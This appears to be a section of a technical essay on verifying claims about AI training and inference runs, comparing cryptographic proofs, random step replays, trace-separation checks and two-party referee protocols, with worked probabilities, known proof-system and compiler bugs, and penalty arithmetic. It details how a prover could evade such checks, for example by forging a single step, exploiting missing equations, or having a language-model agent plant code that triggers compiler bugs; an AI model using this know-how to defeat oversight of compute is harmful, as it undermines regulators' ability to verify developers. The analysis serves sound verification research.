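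The design is more convincing for checking a limit on computation. Every training step that uses several machines produces a round of communication between them, and devices on the network can count these rounds. The verifier can compare the count with the declared number of steps, so the check covers all the steps rather than a sample. A model larger than declared would have weight matrices of the wrong shape, so opening the commitment to its starting weights should expose it.

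If the prover used twice as much data as declared, half of the steps would have undeclared inputs, and checking seven randomly chosen inputs would reveal this with 99% probability. If the prover used 10% more data than declared, the verifier would need to check 49. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000–25,000. The audit would not catch a run on chips that have no observing device, or one undeclared batch among a million.

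### Whether probabilistically checkable proofs justify sampling steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues support their design by appealing to the *PCP theorem*, a 1990s result about probabilistically checkable proofs. They write that randomly checking local snapshots is enough to verify a whole computation, and that they extend this framework to training.

The theorem concerns statements whose ordinary written proofs a computer can check in a reasonable time. "This computation leads to that result" is such a statement, and the record of all the steps is its proof. According to the theorem, a prover can rewrite any such proof in a form that is at most polynomially longer and that a verifier can check by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the computation is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true statement, and it rejects a false statement with probability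 at least 1/2, whatever the prover wrote down. Repeating the test makes the chance of accepting a false statement as small as desired.

In a plain record of steps, a single false step can make the result wrong. For example, a prover might claim that starting at 0 and adding 1 a million times gives 1,000,001. The prover can count correctly to 500,000, jump to 500,002 and continue correctly from there. Only that one step is false, so a verifier who checks 40 random steps will miss it 99.996% of the time.

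The rewritten proof avoids this by encoding the record so that a single false step affects nearly all of the encoded record. In the counting example, the false step has an error value of 1 and every other step has an error value of 0. The polynomial of degree below a million that passes through these values is 0 at fewer than a million points, so checking a random point in a large finite field would almost certainly reveal the error. A complete construction must also test that the prover wrote down values of such a polynomial and calculated them from the committed record.

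Computing the polynomial at a random point requires the error values of all the steps, including those the verifier would never have drawn. The prover would have to process the whole record in encoded form, which is the work that sampling is meant to avoid. A proof that the theorem makes easy to check can still take a lot of computation to produce. For training, the theorem supports systems that encode every step, but not sampling steps from a plain record.

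Each proof uses error-spreading encodings, so a prover cannot hide a false multiplication among the operations that the proof covers. The encodings do not cover steps, layers or matrix entries that the verifier did not select. The chain of hashes doesn't check these either. It prevents the prover from changing its claims about each step, but doesn't establish that the claims follow from one another.

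Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more careful in their formal analysis than in their introduction, distinguishing a valid run from a record that is valid wherever the verifier checked. They state that their proofs establish the first only up to the sampling error. They mention that recursive proofs of every step would remove the error from sampling steps. At $14,000 per step, this would cost $1.4 billion for a run of 100,000 steps, fourteen times the training budget. Each proof would still cover only a sample of the step's matrix entries.

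### Relying on neural networks to spread the errors

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also proposes checking only small parts of a plain record, but gives a different reason why this might work. The protocol is for inference, where a company runs a model for customers who want to know that it used the promised model. The company commits to a *trace*, the intermediate values the network computed on the way to its answer. The verifier then asks for a few of these values along random paths from the output back to the input.

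The security argument assumes that if two neural networks behave differently enough, their intermediate values also differ in many places. This property is called trace separation. If it holds, a company that ran a smaller model would have a trace that is wrong nearly everywhere, so checking a few random paths would expose it. Separation has a similar role to the encoding in a probabilistically checkable proof, but researchers have observed it only in some networks, and there is no mathematical guarantee that it holds for all of them.

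Anchuri and colleagues found the required separation in ResNet-18 image classifiers and in Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. They also tried to construct false traces, for example by using gradient descent to find intermediate values that would fit a different model's output, but every attempt was detected. Producing a proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes, though the proofs are somewhat larger than those of full cryptographic systems.

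They say the protocol trades soundness for efficiency, and recommend it where a customer makes many queries or a company would pay a penalty if caught. It suits a customer who fears getting a cheaper model than promised. Its assumption concerns models that behave differently from the promised one, so it offers little protection against a model with a backdoor, which gives the same answers on almost all inputs.

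### One proof per billion tokens

Participants in a 2026 online discussion of compute verification discussed how to confirm that a data centre runs only approved models and does not secretly train new ones. One participant argued that even very slow proofs are practical for this, because language models produce text one token at a time and a large data centre produces an enormous number of tokens.

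In the participant's experiments, proving that a committed model had produced a token took over a million times as much computation as producing it. If the operator sets aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs, the fraction of tokens it can prove is

0.001 / 1,000,000 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The verifier can therefore demand a proof for one random token in every billion. An operator who produces a billion false tokens escapes detection about 37% of the time, and one who produces three billion about 5% of the time. The participant first reasoned that a billion tokens carry only a few gigabytes of hidden information, too little to help much with secret training.

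In the comments, the same participant corrected this estimate. Along with each token, a model produces intermediate data, called keys and values, which it needs for later tokens. A false step could hide information in these as well. For a large model they take up about 30 kilobytes per token, according to a chatbot's estimate, so a billion false steps could carry about 30 terabytes. The participant still considered this tolerable.

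Another commenter had asked specialists, who said that the proof would have to cover every earlier token in the conversation. With 10,000 earlier tokens on average, the operator could prove only one token in ten trillion. The original participant replied that the operator could publish hashes of all keys and values, so that the proof for one token could take the keys and values of earlier tokens as given. This seems right, but it makes the conversation another chain of steps. If the operator falsified the keys and values for one token and computed the later tokens correctly from them, the verifier would find out only by drawing the falsified token.

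The experiments used tiny models and short inputs, and the proofs hid the weights but not the architecture. Proving a version of the model in whole-number arithmetic was about ten times faster, but its results differed slightly, which gave the operator some choice of tokens and could hide about 0.3 bits in each. The participant also warned that the conclusion contradicted the views of people with much more expertise and might well be wrong.

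Even if the argument holds for inference, it does not apply to training, because a single false training step can hide an entire undeclared run, while a billion false tokens may do little harm. Training also has far fewer steps to sample from. With the same slowdown and the same 0.1% of computing power, a run of a million steps would have only one chance in a thousand of containing any proved step. Proving 299 of its steps would take 299 times as much computation as the run itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore have to sample within each step too, which they estimate reduces the computation needed to prove a step to about 14 times that needed to perform it.

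### Disputes between two parties who repeated the run

Having a second party repeat the whole run can reveal a single false step among a million, without proving any step or relying on a random check to select the false one. In the protocol of Srivastava and colleagues, the client hires an auditor to do this. In Verde, by Arun and colleagues, the client gives the same job to several providers and accepts the result if they all report the same one. If they disagree, a referee finds out who is wrong.

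The referee can find where the parties diverged without repeating the run. Both parties have committed to their states after every step. They agree on the starting point and disagree on the final weights, so in a run of a million steps, the referee first compares their hashes at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the parties diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. Each comparison halves the range, so about 20 are enough to find a step where the parties agree on the state before it but not after it. The referee then searches the operations within that step in the same way and repeats only the one where the parties diverge.

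This gives an all-or-nothing guarantee if at least one party is honest and has repeated every step. Even if the prover changed only one bit of one weight, an honest party's final hash will differ from the prover's as long as the change survives to the end of the run. The referee then finds the false step with certainty, unless someone has broken the hash function. Anchuri and colleagues offer a similar protocol for inference, in which a client uses two competing servers to identify the correct output. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length.

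The referee saves computation, but the second party has to repeat the whole training run. For the largest models, somebody would have to pay for that run and give the second party the data and weights. Both parties also need bit-for-bit identical arithmetic, or two honest runs would end in a dispute. If the parties collude, they can submit the same false result, and the referee will never be called.

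## What a pass or a failure entitles the verifier to conclude

Every method of checking a training run ends with the verifier accepting or rejecting a formal statement. But the verifier usually wants to know whether the developer's claim is true. Getting from "accepted" to "the claim is true" takes four premises:

- The check rarely accepts false statements.
- The assumptions behind the check hold, and its software has no error that a prover can exploit.
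- The formal statement describes the computation that actually took place.
- If the formal statement is true, the claim is true as well.

Suppose a developer claims to have trained a model only on licensed text, and proves the run with a soundness error of 2^−100. This supports only the premise that the check rarely accepts false statements. However small this error is, the verifier could still accept a false claim because the proof system lacks an equation, a compiler altered the training program, or the committed text contains pirated books.

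### How common cheating is

An error rate is the probability of a wrong verdict, given that the prover cheated or that it didn't. The verifier has to reason the other way, from the verdict to the probability that the prover cheated, and this also depends on how many provers cheat in the first place. Suppose that 1,000 provers take a test with a detection power of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and that 100 of them are dishonest. On average, the results are:

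| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 900 honest provers | 891 | 9 |
| 100 dishonest provers | 5 | 95 |

Of the 896 provers who pass, 5 are dishonest, or 0.6%. Of the 104 who fail, 95 are dishonest, or 91%.

These figures assume that the test catches every kind of cheating equally well. Suppose instead that half of the dishonest provers forge a single step, which a spot check practically never catches. These 50 provers pass, along with an average of 2.5 of the other 50, so 5.6% of those who pass are dishonest, ten times the earlier figure. The test still has 95% power against the kind of cheating its designers measured it on.

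When cheating is rarer, a prover who fails is less likely to be dishonest. If 1% of 10,000 provers are dishonest, 95 of the 100 dishonest provers and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones fail, so the probability that a prover who fails is dishonest is only 49%. A verifier who penalised everyone who failed would penalise more honest provers than dishonest ones.

A verifier can't calculate such percentages for a real case, because nobody knows what share of AI developers would cheat in a training audit. It can still work out how much a result should change the odds that the prover is dishonest. With the original test, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.05/0.99, or about 1/20, and a failure multiplies them by 0.95/0.01, or 95. Odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 178 after a pass and about 11 to 1 after a failure. If the verifier suspects that the prover forged one step in a million, passing 299 random replays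 multiplies the odds of that forgery by 0.9997, which barely changes them.

A second test after a failure helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. In the example with 1% dishonest provers, a second independent failure raises the probability of dishonesty from 49% to about 99%. But if an unusual reference run caused the first failure, repeating the test with the same reference run would mostly repeat the mistake.

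With a cryptographic proof, the share of dishonest provers hardly matters as long as the other premises hold. Even if 999 of every 1,000 provers were dishonest and each made one attempt, a statement accepted with a soundness error of 2^−100 would have about an 8 in 10^28 chance of being false.

### Doubt about the argument itself

Should anyone believe a number like 8 in 10^28? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss this problem for scientific reports that assign tiny probabilities to catastrophes. They point out that such a report only gives the probability of the event on the condition that the report's argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the probability the reader needs is

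P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

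Suppose a cryptographic proof has a soundness error of 2^−100, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system has a flaw that the prover knows how to exploit. The probability that a cheating prover gets a false statement accepted is then almost exactly 1 in 1,000. The flaw contributes about 10^27 times as much to this probability as the soundness error does, so reducing the soundness error to 2^−128 would have almost no effect, while halving the chance of such a flaw would roughly halve the probability.

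The same doubt barely affects a spot check. A prover that forged 1% of the steps escapes 299 checks with a probability of 4.95%, and adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of an exploitable flaw raises this to about 5.05%. The proof is still about 50 times less likely to miss the forgery in this example, and about 1,000 times less likely if the prover forged a single step out of a million. Both advantages are far smaller than the stated error probabilities suggest.

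*Probing the Improbable* answers two objections that also apply here. The first is that doubt about an argument could lower the probability as easily as raise it. This is true of moderate estimates, but when the stated probability is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The second is that the situation is hopeless because no argument can rule out its own flaws. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining doubt. If a verifier requires proofs from two systems, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Real systems may share a hash function, a compiler or a misreading of the training rule, which makes the gain smaller, and running the same flawed system twice gives no gain at all.

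*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10^−40. A verifier should treat a soundness error of 2^−128, which is nearly as small, with the same caution.

### Flaws in real proof systems

The 1 in 1,000 was an assumption, and the history of proof systems gives some idea of whether it is reasonable. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities in software for SNARKs, which are short cryptographic proofs that anyone can check without interacting with the prover. The reports date from 2018 to 2024 and come from 107 security audits, 16 public disclosures and several bug trackers. Of the 141 vulnerabilities, 124 threatened soundness. Ninety-nine vulnerabilities were in the *circuit*, the set of equations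 that describes the computation, and in 95 of these the equations were too permissive, so wrong values could satisfy them.

Of the 107 audits, 75 reported vulnerabilities specific to SNARKs, so such mistakes are common even among specialists. These counts do not give the probability that a finished system has a flaw, because developers normally fix what auditors report and nobody can count the flaws that auditors missed.

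Later work found more such bugs in systems already in use. Much of it concerns zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs, which spare developers from writing separate equations for each program. In *Arguzz*, Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs in three of them. Earlier audits had missed one of these bugs, which earned a $50,000 reward. In *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026) also tested six and found 14 unknown bugs, which the developers have since fixed. Their tool detected only 25 of 37 known bugs, so it probably missed some unknown ones too. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe a critical flaw that an AI auditing tool found in a library for the zkVM OpenVM. The flaw was outside the proving system, but it allowed a prover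 to forge the result of a cryptographic check in any program that used the library.

A known OpenVM bug from the tests by Wen and colleagues shows how small such a mistake can be. The system splits a 12-bit number into a lower part and an upper part and checks that

lower part + 256 · upper part = the number used in the calculation

The lower part has to be below 256 and the upper part below 16, but the equations did not enforce the upper part's limit. The correct parts for 4,095 are 255 and 15. If a prover replaced the 15 with 31, the system would calculate with 8,191 and still produce a valid proof.

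Proofs of machine learning contain many of these limits, and each one adds proving time, so developers have a reason to remove those that look unnecessary. In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that on average about a quarter of the equations in the circuits they studied could be removed safely. They also explain that removal is risky because two limits may each be redundant only while the other is in place. Suppose that x + y = 10 and that both x and y must lie between 0 and 10. A developer can safely remove either limit, because it follows from the equation and the other limit. If the developer removes both, x = 50 and y = −40 become acceptable.

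In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack that had exploited such a flaw. But in September 2026, the payment network Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) report in *Proving the Wrong Program* that Payy's own equations were correct and that the error was in the underlying proof system.

Payy could at least see that the money was gone, but a verifier of training receives only the proof. A forged proof that exploits a missing equation passes verification, so the verifier might never find out. The proof systems for training are also newer than those that protect money, and fewer people have had a reason to attack them. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an exploitable flaw therefore looks optimistic for any of them today. A verifier can reduce the risk by paying for audits and bug bounties. It can also demand a few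 random replays along with the proof, which would catch a large forgery even if the proof system failed.

### Which program the proof covers

People read and approve source code, but a zkVM proves the execution of the machine code compiled from it. If the compiler makes a mistake, the result can differ from what the source code prescribes, even though the proof is valid and the proof system has no errors.

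Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson collected 88 known bugs in the compiler software for Rust, the language in which most such programs are written. On SP1, a popular zkVM, 48 of them made a small demonstration program output a wrong result that the system would have proved. The bugs rarely cause wrong results by accident. When the researchers built 13 existing programs with both faulty and corrected compilers, the outputs matched on every input they tried.

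Such a bug is easier to trigger on purpose. Researchers gave a language-model agent 20 software projects and asked it for changes that would look like ordinary improvements, preserve the meaning of the source code, and trigger a known compiler bug. The agent succeeded in 11 of them, at a cost of about $40 per project. One change affected a program that edits signed photographs and proves that the edit was correct. The source code is still correct, so a reviewer would find no mistake in it. But when the compiled program is run to darken a picture by 128 levels, it does nothing, and the proof certifies the unchanged picture as the darkened version.

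In that study the attacker only contributes code, whereas a developer under audit usually writes the whole program. A verifier who relies on a zkVM should therefore choose the compiler version and compile the approved source code independently, to confirm that the proof refers to the same machine code. Systems that prove training without a zkVM have a similar gap between the training code and the equations that represent it. Those equations may also use different arithmetic from the released model, as discussed earlier for fixed-point proofs.

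The verifier must also check that the values in the proof are the ones it cares about. In June 2026, thieves twice stole about $2 million from old contracts of Aztec, a privacy service for the Ethereum blockchain. Protos' *Aztec Network hit by second hack this week* cites a security firm that blamed both thefts on "public input binding issues", which means that the software did not ensure that the values it acted on were the ones the proof covered. For training, the corresponding mistake would be to check a proof about one committed model and then approve a file with different weights. If the commitment is a plain hash, the verifier can prevent this by hashing the file and comparing the result with the commitment in the proof. If the commitment hides the weights, the developer has to open it for the verifier or prove that it matches the file.

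### From the statement to the claim

Even a true statement about the right program may not imply the claim. A proof about one run doesn't rule out further training on undeclared chips. Committed records can also be incomplete. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a system for auditing such records in which hashes and signatures protect against altered items, but only evidence from outside the system protects against the owner leaving items out. For training, that evidence might be an inventory of chips or a count of the traffic between them.

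A pass also doesn't establish that the developer has labelled the data correctly. When a developer commits to a file called "licensed books", the commitment fixes the file's contents but doesn't show who owns the rights. A verifier who can read the file may recognise some of the books. If the data is secret, someone other than the developer has to vouch for it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, suggest a way to do this for personal data. Each person would sign their own record, and the developer would prove that every record in the training set carries a valid signature from a different person. They leave open how to do this efficiently.

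They mainly study a similar gap in proofs about a model's quality. They show that a dishonest provider can obtain a valid proof that its model is over 99% accurate on an audit set the provider knew in advance, even though the model is less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography works correctly, but the proof covers only the audit set, and the auditor wants to know how the model performs on other data.

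Their remedy is to make the test data independent of the model. As in zkLLMPoT, the provider commits to its model before it sees the test examples, which the auditor draws fresh and at random. Many other schemes don't specify this order, or they allow public test sets. Luck and colleagues examined nine schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The auditor also needs new examples for each audit, since a provider that has seen the old ones can prepare for them.

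With independent data, the auditor can work out what a pass means for examples outside the test. Suppose it wants models with an error rate of at most 5%, draws 10,000 examples, and allows a margin of two percentage points, so that a model passes if it gets at most 7% of the examples wrong. With n examples and a margin of δ, the probability that the measured error differs from the true one by more than δ is at most

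2 · e^(−2nδ²)

which is about 0.0007 here. A model whose true error rate is 5% or less therefore fails with a probability of at most 0.0007, and a model whose true error rate is above 9% passes with at most the same probability. Between 5% and 9%, the auditor has no guarantee either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

An auditor can draw new questions to test a finished model. To check claims about how the model was trained, however, it must rely on the training data the provider supplies, and fresh test data can't remove that reliance.

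A verifier can put an upper limit on the chance that a claim is false by adding up the probabilities of its remaining doubts. If, after accepting a proof, it sees a 0.1% chance that someone exploited a flaw, a 1% chance that the proof covers the wrong program and a 10% chance that undeclared training took place, the claim is false with a probability of at most 11.1%. The soundness error of 2^−100 is too small to matter to this total. Because undeclared training is the largest doubt, this verifier would learn more from inspecting the developer's data centres than from a better proof.

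### What a failure shows

When a verifier rejects a cryptographic proof, it can conclude that this proof does not establish the statement, but not that the statement is false. The statement may be true and the prover may have sent a damaged file or used outdated software. The proof system may also be at fault. Of the 141 vulnerabilities in the survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, 14 threatened completeness, for example by preventing an honest prover from proving a true statement. Of the 12 working changes that the language-model agent wrote for Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 8 made the program fail on a valid input, so no proof of the expected result was possible.

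When an all-or-nothing check rejects a claim, the verifier can't tell how serious the fault is, because a wrong last digit and an invented model produce the same failure. To find out, the verifier has to ask for the data or replay part of the run.

The verifier learns much more from a failed spot check. It can see which step failed and by how much, and if the record was committed, someone else can replay that step to confirm the result. If 10 out of 299 randomly chosen steps fail, the verifier can also estimate that about 3.3% of all steps are false, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6% to 6.1%. Before drawing that conclusion, it should rule out noise by repeating the failed steps on the same type of chip.

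Distributional tests fall between these two cases. An unusual score may help the verifier choose which part of the run to replay. On its own, the score only shows that the run differed from the honest runs used for comparison. An honest developer trying a new training method could also produce such a run.

A prover who doesn't answer also fails the audit, but that doesn't prove cheating, since machines break and files disappear. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) requires in its security definition that an honest party practically never accuse another of cheating merely for stopping.

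After a failure, a verifier can refuse to rely on the claim without showing that anyone lied, because the burden of proof is on the prover. But to accuse or fine the prover, it needs evidence of a false record, preferably evidence that a third party can check. A replayed step with its commitments can provide this evidence, though a rejected proof usually can't.

### Penalties and deterrence

Fines matter because a check with low detection power can still prevent cheating if the prover has enough to lose. In cryptography, this idea goes back to an earlier version of Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010). A *covert adversary* is willing to break the rules in any way but doesn't want to be caught. According to *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), honest parties only need to detect this adversary's cheating with a certain probability, on the assumption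 that the risk of a financial penalty or a damaged reputation will deter it. Some protocols of this kind also produce a certificate of cheating that anyone can check and that doesn't reveal the honest parties' private data.

Suppose a prover gains G if it cheats and escapes, loses R if the verifier catches it, and cares only about the average outcome. If the probability of getting caught is p, cheating brings in (1 − p) · G − p · R on average. This is zero or less if

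p ≥ G / (G + R)

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* gives the formula and two examples. If the verifier catches 10% of cheaters, the penalty has to be at least 9 times the gain, and if it catches 5%, at least 19 times.

For a training run of a million steps, the penalty needed to deter cheating depends heavily on the kind of cheating. A provider that skips a tenth of the steps might save $1 million. Replaying 29 random steps would catch it about 95% of the time, so a penalty of about $53,000 is enough. A developer might instead gain $1 million by training on pirated books and hide this in a single forged step. Even 299 replays would catch the forgery only 0.03% of the time, so the penalty would have to be about $3.3 billion.

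Deterrence still reduces the number of replays needed. If the verifier can impose a $1 billion penalty, the formula requires a detection probability of only about 0.1%, which takes about 1,000 replays instead of the 950,000 needed for 95%.

Two things can ruin this calculation. One is a prover who can try again in secret, for example by preparing several records and submitting the one that passes. If the verifier catches each attempt with a probability of 10%, all of five independent attempts fail only once in 100,000 cases, and the penalty has to be 99,999 times the gain. The other is false alarms. If the test rejects honest provers with probability α, honesty costs α · R on average, and the penalty has to satisfy

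R ≥ (1 − p) · G / (p − α)

With p = 10% and α = 1%, this raises the minimum from 9 to 10 times the gain. As p approaches α, the minimum grows without limit, so no penalty deters cheating if the test rejects cheaters no more often than honest provers. A large penalty also harms honest developers who fail by chance. With a false alarm rate of 1% and a penalty of $3.3 billion, an honest developer would lose an average of $33 million per audit and have good reason to refuse audits. The verifier therefore needs to confirm a failure before it fines anyone.

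One objection to the whole approach is that it assumes a penalty without providing one. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries* (2020) notes that definitions of this kind aim to detect tampering and don't consider what happens afterwards. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) observes that even the version with public certificates does not explicitly punish a party who is caught, and works out payments to supply the penalty. A deposit could serve as the penalty for a company that rents out computing power. It is harder to see what would deter a government that expects a military advantage from a forbidden model, or a company that would go bankrupt without one. A fine would not undo the training, and a company that had gone bankrupt could not pay $3.3 billion.

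Loss of reputation is a weaker substitute. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) analyses providers who answer many queries and face more suspicion the more they cheat. If a provider could lower its risk of detection by cheating more, no mechanism based on reputation would deter it. The analysis also depends on repeated dealings, but a developer may train only a few very large models in a decade, so one successful deception could be worth more to it than its reputation.

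Penalties also change the mix of cheaters. In the example where half of 100 dishonest provers forge a single step, suppose fines make the other 50 honest. This halves the number of cheaters, but their share of the provers who pass falls only from 5.6% to 5.0%, because the test was already catching most of the 50 who were deterred.

### Conclusions by method and outcome

The entries in the table apply when the check's software and assumptions are sound and the prover committed to its record or model before any random draw.

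| Method | What the verifier may conclude from a pass | What the verifier may conclude from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof of every step | The declared program turns the committed data into the committed weights. Other runs and the origin of the data remain open. | The statement is unproven. The cause and size of the fault are unknown. |
| Cryptographic proof of a test score | The committed model has this score on these examples. If they were fresh and random, it would score about the same on others from the same source. | A valid proof of a low score shows poor performance on these examples. An invalid proof shows nothing about the score. |
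| Random replays | After 299 passes, fewer than 1% of the steps are false, with 95% confidence. A single false step remains possible. | The failed steps do not match the record, by a known amount. Noise is a possible cause until a repetition rules it out. |
| Cryptographic proofs of random steps | The same as for random replays, without a tolerance for noise if the proof covers the chips' own arithmetic. | The selected step is unproven. The size of the fault is unknown. |
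| Distributional or memorization test | The evidence resembles that from honest runs. This counts only against kinds of cheating that the test is known to catch. | The run is unusual, which justifies a replay but not yet an accusation. |
| Repetition by a second party, with a referee | The result is correct if at least one of the two parties is honest. | The referee can name the first false operation and the party responsible for it. |
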